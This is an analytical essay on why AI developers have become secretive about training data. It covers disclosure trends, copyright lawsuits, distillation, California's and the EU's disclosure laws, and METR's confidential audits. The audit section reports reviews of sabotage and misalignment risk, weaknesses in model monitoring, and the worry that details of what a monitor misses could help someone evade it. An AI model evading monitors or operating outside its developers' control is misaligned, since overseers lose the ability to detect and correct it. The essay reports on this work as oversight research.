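### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which listed five sources of training text, with the size of each and its share of the training. Filtered pages from Common Crawl came to 410 billion tokens and made up 60% of the text used in training. The other sources were web pages that Reddit users had linked to, English Wikipedia and two collections of books. The paper also explained how the team removed poor pages and duplicates, and how far the training text overlapped with the tests used to score the model.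 The main omission was the origin of the two book collections, which the paper called Books1 and Books2.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not list the sources of the model's training data. The company said only that it had trained the model on public data, such as internet text, and data licensed from others. It withheld the model's size and design, the hardware, the computing power, the training method and how it had built the dataset. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on whether to publish them.

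Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing of the two reasons. He regarded training data as a kind of technology and said OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason it didn't disclose the number of weights.

Other developers soon disclosed less too. In 2022, Google published the proportions of web pages, books, conversations and code in the training data for its PaLM model, but in May 2023 it gave only broad categories for PaLM 2. Meta's first Llama paper, in February 2023, listed each data source. For Llama 2, that July, Meta disclosed only the dataset's total size and that it was a new mix of publicly available data.

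### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of what developers disclose is an annual index that began in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company names its five largest sources of licensed data. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

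The average score was about 41 out of 100. Companies met 31% of the indicators on how they acquire data, but only 15% of those on the data's properties, such as its size, languages and subject matter. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of these properties. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Brown and colleagues had tried to measure this overlap for GPT-3.

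The average appears to have risen sharply from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fallen back, but the scores are hard to compare across years. Of the 100 indicators in the latest edition, 55 are new and only nine are unchanged. The researchers deliberately made some indicators stricter, so a company that disclosed the same information in both years could have lost points. Fourteen companies prepared their own reports in 2024, compared with seven in 2025, and companies that do so tend to score higher.

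Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computing power and energy its model used in 2024 but no longer does. Scores fell by 14 points for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, a French developer, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six or fewer. The safest conclusion from the index is that developers disclose very little about data. The size and timing of the decline are clearer from the papers on individual models.

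### Commercial rivalry came first

OpenAI stopped describing its training data long before it could have run out of public text. Even in 2024, the largest known training datasets were only a small fraction of the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Most of the big licensing deals also came after GPT-4's release. Villalobos and colleagues had published their first forecast of a shortage in 2022, so OpenAI had some warning and may already have been planning to buy data. But that would not explain why it also withheld details of the hardware and the model's design.

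General competition explains this better. A company that wants to slow its rivals has reason to withhold everything that would help them, as OpenAI did. Hemmadi (2024) reports in *Publish or profit* that companies began to reconsider what they published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed how much money they could make by selling models. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, recalled that before then "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time".

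Some companies kept publishing research but withheld proprietary data. ServiceNow, a business software company, told Hemmadi that it was less likely to publish research on technology it was building into products. When it did publish, it replaced its private datasets with public ones. Cohere's research group released a multilingual model along with the data behind it, but the company held back proprietary data and some performance improvements from its commercial models. Both companies treated data as worth hiding in its own right, as the scarcity explanation predicts.

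### Lawsuits over copyright

A list of training data can also be evidence in court. Meta's first Llama paper named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as one of its sources. In July 2023 several authors sued Meta, citing that paper in their complaint. Llama 2 came out eleven days later with a vaguer description of its training data. That was too soon for this lawsuit to be the reason, but the legal risk was already obvious because programmers had sued over OpenAI's coding model the previous November and other authors had sued OpenAI in June. Meta did not return to a full list with later models.

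Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion in *Bartz* suggests how much such a list might cost a developer. The settlement covered nearly half a million books, at roughly $3,000 each. The judge had ruled that training on the books was lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A developer may therefore face more legal risk from how it obtained a book than from training on it, and a detailed disclosure would reveal the source.

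Keeping sources secret makes lawsuits harder to bring but doesn't prevent them. Courts can force developers to disclose their sources, though not always easily. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta told copyright plaintiffs it had trained its AI on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, which the judge called "rather fanciful" at a hearing in September 2026. Plaintiffs can also look for evidence by prompting the model. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that song lyrics OpenAI's model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies.

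Fear of lawsuits and the wish to guard unique data should lead to opposite patterns of disclosure. A developer worried about copyright would name the data it bought and say little about what it scraped, while one guarding unique data would describe the public web pages that everyone uses and hide its purchases.

The evidence is mixed. Developers publicly announced many of their deals with news publishers, which fits the copyright explanation. Yet of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM named its main sources of licensed data. Confidentiality clauses don't account for this, because Wan and colleagues generally gave credit to companies that explained that a contract prevented them from answering. Rivals also learn little from the announcement of a deal with a famous newspaper, since they can guess that newspapers are useful. They might learn more from the names of smaller suppliers.

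### Developers that release the model but not the data

Some developers publish their models' weights. If developers withheld information about training data only because they were secretive in general, those that publish weights should disclose much more about their data than those that don't.

Developers that release their models' weights disclose about as little about data acquisition as those that don't. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three influential developers that released weights, average 22% on the index for data acquisition. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose flagship models were closed, average 21%. On basic information about the model, such as its size and design, the three open developers average 75% and the four closed ones about 6%. The open developers have let competitors use their finished models while withholding most of the information about data that would help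 them build new ones.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Non-profit and public projects are the main exceptions. The Allen Institute publishes the data for its Olmo models, and a Swiss public consortium has released a model's weights, data and training code.

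Unique data or copyright could explain this pattern, but neither does so completely. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all disclosed the total size of their training data, but not the share in each language. Either figure would be of little use to a plaintiff in a copyright case, but a competitor trying to build a multilingual model might want to know the language shares.

It is hard to argue that outside pressures leave developers no choice, because IBM scored 95 overall on the index and met every indicator on data while facing the same copyright law as everyone else. IBM and the other two companies near the top sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know about legal risks before they build on a model. IBM also has less to protect, since it said one of its Granite models cost about $10 million in total to develop, far less than the leading developers spend.

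### Safety and security

OpenAI's second reason for withholding details of GPT-4 was safety. Full instructions for building a powerful model could help a reckless developer or a hostile government make one. Disclosing data sources can also be risky, because an attacker who knew which websites a developer used for training could plant misleading text on them.

These concerns justify hiding some details, such as which dangerous topics a developer filtered out and how. They are a weaker reason to withhold a rough breakdown of the training data by language or subject. They also don't apply well to developers that publish weights, since an attacker who can download a model doesn't need to rebuild it. Companies sometimes find they can discuss sensitive subjects safely. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both described how they protect their models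 from theft in enough detail to earn credit in the index.

### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Distillation has also made developers more secretive about the text their own models produce. A rival that trains on this text gets part of what the developer paid for but pays only for the queries.

Models that reason step by step produce even more valuable training data. Before answering, they write out a long trace in which they try an approach, notice mistakes and start again. Another model can learn from this trace how to solve a hard problem, as well as the correct answer. People rarely write down their thinking this fully. A published proof, for instance, usually leaves out the dead ends.

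DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model (2025) showed how well training on another model's outputs can work. The company trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics contest. The same starting model scored 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by rewarding right answers to practice problems. Another 2025 paper, *s1* by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, roughly doubled an open model's score on the same contest by training it on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini.

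Collecting traces can cost far less than paying experts to write worked solutions. If a trace averages 5,000 tokens and a provider charges $10 per million tokens, 800,000 traces would cost $40,000. Paying experts $50 per solution for the same number would cost $40 million.

Developers responded by hiding their models' reasoning traces. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning. It cited competitive advantage. It also said that it wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, which meant leaving it unpolished, and that it did not want to show users unpolished reasoning. Google and Anthropic had let users read much more of their models' reasoning, but both moved to summaries in May 2025. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full.

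Showing a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace protects the method better than the final answers. A rival can still train on those answers or ask the model to explain its solution in detail. Outside researchers who study how models behave also cannot see the full trace unless the developer gives them special access.

Fear of distillation explains well why developers hide their models' reasoning, but not why they hide their training data, since a list of datasets wouldn't help someone copy a model's answers. Developers that use distillation might have a reason to hide their training data, because providers' terms commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. About half the companies in the index disclosed which other models their own depended on.

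Rivals want a developer's model outputs as synthetic training data, partly because good human demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect. As human data become scarcer, developers have more reason to protect these outputs as well.

### California's disclosure law

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data in public. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind any system it offers to Californians. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) sets out the twelve topics it must cover. The developer must give:

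- the sources or owners of its datasets, and whether it bought or licensed them
- how the data serve the system's purpose, what kinds of data they are and how many data points they contain
- whether they include copyrighted or otherwise protected material, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- whether and why it cleaned or processed them, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data.

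The law covers free systems and applies retroactively to systems released since 2022. It exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence, but LawAI, an AI law research group, notes that it has no exemption for trade secrets. The law doesn't set its own penalties, so California would probably have to enforce it through a general law against unfair competition.

OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to the summary, collection began around 2018. In 2020, when no law required it, the company published a much more detailed account of GPT-3's data. Anthropic also posted a general summary. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing may learn from these summaries where to start looking, but the law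 doesn't require developers to list individual works.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that these statements are too vague to hold anyone to account, and that even a complete list of the data would not explain why a developer chose it. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own web crawlers, and nobody outside the companies knows how the crawlers prioritise pages. The order of collection could favour older, English-language sites without any single dataset looking unusual.

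### xAI's challenge

xAI, the developer of the Grok models and now part of SpaceX, sued California in December 2025 to block the law. The next day it posted a limited summary of its own, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It argues that fuller disclosure would take its property without compensation, that the state is unlawfully compelling it to speak, and that the law is too vague to follow.

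In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning them. It argues that a model trained on data that competitors lack can respond in ways their models cannot, and that if it named its sources, competitors would immediately acquire whatever they were missing. To show that it treats this information as secret, xAI describes confidentiality agreements, security alerts and access that expires when a project ends.

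On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or notably larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The judge wrote of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, but that was not enough to block the law in the meantime.

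xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the arguments on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, and the lower court has paused the rest of the case until it is over. The result could still matter well beyond California. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling on free speech could undermine other laws that require AI companies to disclose information.

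### The European Union's summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission began enforcing it a year later. Developers must publish the summary when they release a new model or risk penalties, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). The Act also requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting website owners' opt-outs from text mining.

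The Commission's template is more specific than the California law. A developer has to name the large public datasets it used. It also has to list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text they supplied, with a lighter rule for small companies. It must also say whether it used licensed data, users' data and synthetic data. A copyright holder can at least check whether a large website is on the list.

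Unlike AB 2013, the Act directs regulators to take trade secrets into account. It calls for a summary that is broad rather than technically detailed, so the template lets developers say they have licensed data without naming the sellers. Developers report the amount of text in very wide bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. GPT-3's data and the roughly 6 trillion tokens behind Olmo 3 would both fall in that band, so a rival could learn almost nothing from the answer.

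This approach requires the most detail about scraped websites, where copyright disputes are most likely, and the least about licensed data, where developers may have an advantage to protect. If avoiding lawsuits were the only reason for secrecy, developers would have little use for the lighter requirements on licensed data.

### Whether a description of data can be a trade secret

Supporters of disclosure compare these summaries to food labels. Coca-Cola, for example, prints its ingredients on every can but keeps its recipe secret. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argues in *Why Training Data Is Not a Trade Secret* that many AI systems used the same well-known datasets, such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and that the innovation is in how a developer prepares and uses them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) adds that xAI is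 claiming secrecy over material it obtained from other people.

California has told the appeals court that its law requires only factual, high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Supporters also say the public needs the information. In a brief described in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers warn that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions that a model has already seen. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that developers control what the public can learn about AI and that such laws weaken that control.

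xAI's reply is that the combination can be secret even when each ingredient is public. Trade-secret law does protect compilations, and the ownership of the material doesn't settle the matter, since a list of a company's suppliers can be confidential although it owns none of them. The food-label comparison also works better for the data that developers used in 2020 than for the data they commission now. And AB 2013 asks for one thing that a label usually leaves out, which is how much of each ingredient there is.

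Whether a description of training data is a trade secret probably depends on how detailed it is. Every competitor already knows that a leading model trains on web pages, licensed text and synthetic data, so saying so can't reveal a trade secret, but a table of the specialist archives a developer combined, and in what proportions, quite possibly could. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries without suing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks that if California accepts those summaries, xAI will find it much harder to show that the law takes its secrets. He also thinks it helps xAI that the law applies to models released before it existed, when developers had more reason to expect that their data would stay confidential.

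xAI's argument also depends on a particular kind of scarcity. Naming a source helps competitors only if they can get the data too. If a developer had an exclusive licence to a hospital's scans, a rival who read the hospital's name could do little about it. But if the developer had found a neglected public archive, the name might be the whole secret. Public summaries therefore threaten data that are obscure or available under non-exclusive licences more than data that are truly unique.

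Developers can disclose details about training data without making all of them public. *Sokhansanj* contrasts AB 2013 with SB 53, another California AI transparency law, which lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and with laws under which developers give sensitive information to regulators. Courts already use a similar arrangement. In its motion, xAI cites a 2024 order that protected OpenAI's training data from disclosure during a copyright case brought by authors. Under such orders, opposing lawyers and their experts can usually examine confidential material, provided they don't share it.

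### How much of the silence comes from scarcity

Scarcity probably had little to do with why developers began disclosing less in 2023. OpenAI withheld details of its hardware and model design as well as its data, at a time when public text was still plentiful and rivals were rushing to catch up with ChatGPT. Copyright lawsuits better explain why developers that release their models' weights still don't name the websites and books they trained on.

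Scarcity matters more for the data that developers buy or commission, such as specialist archives, expert-written tasks and demonstrations. Rivals would like to know where to find these data. Developers have the least legal reason to hide them, because the owners have often agreed to the sale, but still say very little about them. But competition would produce some secrecy even without a shortage, and xAI has not yet shown a court that its own data are unusual.

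A clear victory for developers in the copyright cases would help to separate these motives. If developers then named the books and websites they had used but still not their suppliers of expert data, it would suggest that they had withheld the books and websites because of lawsuits and were withholding the suppliers because scarce data is valuable.

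## What outside auditors have been allowed to see and publish

Developers that tell the public little about how they train their models have begun to show outside evaluators much more. Most of the public record for 2025 and 2026 comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR's staff have read confidential reports, questioned employees and eventually worked inside Anthropic. They have found it harder to publish evidence than to see it. These limits on publication seem to have little to do with scarce training data.

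### From reading drafts to working on site

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, an internal review, and interviews with staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a newer model, METR read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Seeing the redacted text let METR judge whether the redactions mattered.

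In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside those companies might start operating outside their developers' control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said the access it had in the pilot let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The four companies are competitors, so rivalry doesn't always stop developers from giving the same evaluator access.

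An outside reader can also catch mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a Risk Report, a document in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, partly citing a survey about how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

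METR published the miscount even though it was a small embarrassment for Anthropic. METR expected the company to revise the public version of its report.

### The dispute over who controls the findings

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI endorsed the evaluators' "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies and was backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

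In private, the companies asked for more control than these statements suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported on 13 October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators working in their offices would take what they learned to rivals.

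The two sides discussed having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work, and banning evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observers could protect secrets, but they might also make staff less frank, and they would show the developer what the evaluators were looking for. The ban seems reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't repeat its four-company pilot, and nobody would be well placed to compare different developers' safeguards.

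A separate source, familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators, described a more basic difficulty. The information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the developer considers crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a model has become dangerous because a new training method works unusually well. The evaluator can't fully explain that conclusion without describing the method, which rivals would be eager to learn about.

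Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes confidential details and allows evaluators to say when it has made large cuts.

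The right to announce a cut is valuable even if evaluators can't reveal what developers cut. If evaluators write ten reports and developers quietly block two of the three with damaging findings, the public sees eight reports, only one of them damaging, which looks reassuring. If the evaluators can announce that developers blocked two reports, readers have a good reason to be suspicious.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff got company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic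 said that some information could help malicious actors and that some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive.

Money may also influence auditors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

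### How withheld examples changed METR's view

On 20 October, METR published a review it had conducted under older, weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

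Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. METR gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

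The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review corrected the overly optimistic impression that readers would have gotten from the public report alone.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. The examples were also unflattering, and an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more. Both reasons would apply equally if training data were plentiful.

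The review also depended on Anthropic's own account. Jurkovic and colleagues could notice when an argument was weak or an example contradicted it, but they did not search the company's records for problems it had missed or left out.

### The evidence for faster research

METR had much deeper access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

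Some of this was the kind of information developers guard most closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR passage that lists measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power devoted to each area, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

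The public can check part of the argument. METR published an estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. Internal evidence would help readers choose between the two estimates, but most of the best of it is missing.

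The redactions might matter more because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Outside economists or computer scientists might read the same figures differently, but they can't see them. Mowshowitz complains in particular that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that could stop AI research from speeding up further.

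METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

One comparison between Anthropic's public and private statements has been published. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less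 than two".

The difference bears on whether Anthropic's models had reached a level that the company itself treats as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Disclosing that Anthropic's estimate was uncertain would probably have helped competitors little, and it would have shown the public that the company was closer to its own threshold than the published wording implied.

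### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also learn from employees, who need to know what they are allowed to share. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

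The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about how to share documents, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people whose views it dislikes. Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers shared a trade secret, an embarrassing result or something harmless. Nothing public suggests that they shared training data.

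Whatever the facts, other employees may become more cautious with evaluators. A contract that lets an evaluator interview staff is less useful if the staff fear for their jobs. Written rules on what employees may disclose to an approved evaluator, and through which channels, would help both sides.

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report certain serious dangers or violations to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. This protection does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

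### What governments can see

Government testers also depend largely on developers' cooperation. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model for testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. The institute had regained access by December, when its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) included tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, but the earlier refusal shows that it has no secure right to such access.

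The US government has itself been secretive. Semafor reports that the Trump administration declined to publish its framework for AI security, and that prominent organisations on the left and right asked for its release. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Government testers may see a great deal under such arrangements, but the public can't easily tell which rules they apply or who influences their conclusions.

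Three sets of laws set out what developers must disclose:

- **California.** SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new advanced model and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.
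- **New York.** The RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets similar duties from 2027, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.
- **The European Union.** Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand technical documents about a general-purpose model, including where its training data came from and how the developer selected them. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts and request access to source code. Officials and experts must keep trade secrets confidential.

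Neither of the American state laws requires developers to admit an outside auditor. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how much it involved third-party evaluators, but the developer could in principle report that it involved none. Experts who spoke to Reuters worried that without agreed standards and legislation, companies will dictate how others examine their systems. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they still have considerable choice about whom to invite and on what terms.

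European law comes closest to the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues want, in which officials can see information that a developer's rivals cannot. The public gets a broad summary of the training data, and the regulator can ask for the details. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little experience of how developers respond when it uses them.

### What kind of information was missing

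The cases differ in what outsiders could not see:

| Case | What was missing | Most likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker | Embarrassment, perhaps also a security risk |
| METR's November assessment | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Methods, computing power and capability results |
| Anthropic's public estimate of its research speed | The chance that the speed-up exceeded two | Capability result |
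| OpenAI's dismissals | What the researchers shared | Unknown |
| Anthropic's refusal of a British test | Access to the model | Capability results |
| The US security framework | The framework itself | Government policy |

None of these is clearly a case of withheld training data. The closest is Anthropic's announcement, which uses the phrase "training information", and that could cover datasets as well as methods. The redacted parts of the November assessment might also include information about data, especially in the analysis of bottlenecks. Rivals would want to know if a shortage of data were holding back Anthropic's research, or if the company had found a way around one.

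A developer with unlimited human text would still want to hide how it divides its computing power and how good its unreleased models are, because rivals could use that information. It would also have reasons to hide failures in its monitoring. Competition explains these limits well enough without a data shortage. Reuters points out that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, which makes their secrets even more valuable.

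However, METR was studying misalignment and the speed of research, and had no obvious need to read whole datasets. An auditor checking training data for stolen books, leaked test questions or dangerous biology papers would need to, and might meet more resistance. Scarcity would clearly be weakening oversight if a developer refused such an auditor access because it had bought exclusive rights to the data, or because the seller's licence forbade showing it to anyone else. No such refusal appears in these cases, but evaluators may not have asked for whole datasets.

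### Whether confidential access is enough

METR's work supports part of the case for confidential oversight. Its evaluators saw valuable secrets at several competing companies, and there is no public evidence that they leaked any. Access also affected their judgement. They found a miscounted survey answer, downgraded their view of Anthropic's monitoring and concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. They could have made few of these findings from public documents alone.

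In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, objects that outsiders still have to take too much on trust. Cotra argues that the study of whether AI could escape human control is too immature for auditors simply to verify claims. AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to check as a drug inspector checks a factory, and experts disagree about which measurements would settle the matter. An evaluator therefore mainly contributes a scientific judgement, and other scientists need to see the evidence to assess that judgement.

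Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, gives three reasons to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Developers mostly learn about one another's safety practices from public documents, because sharing details directly with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they have less to gain from moving fast. Publication would also help people tell rigorous evaluators from undemanding ones, whereas under a purely confidential system a company could hire an undemanding evaluator and the public might never notice.

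Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in August 2026, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to explain their conclusions and list what they did not examine, so their disagreement with Cotra is partly about how much to publish. They disagree most about evidence like that in the November assessment, which could help readers judge the risk but also help rivals build more powerful models. Publishing it might speed up the race that worries the evaluators.

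Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He suggests that Congress should obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then check whether the public conclusions matched the evidence, though they would need expert help to interpret it. Another option is to give a second team of evaluators the same access. If that team worked through the redacted evidence separately and also arrived at a figure of about two, outsiders would have much more reason to believe it, without Anthropic's rivals seeing the data. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly argues in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

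## Whether alignment researchers get the data they need

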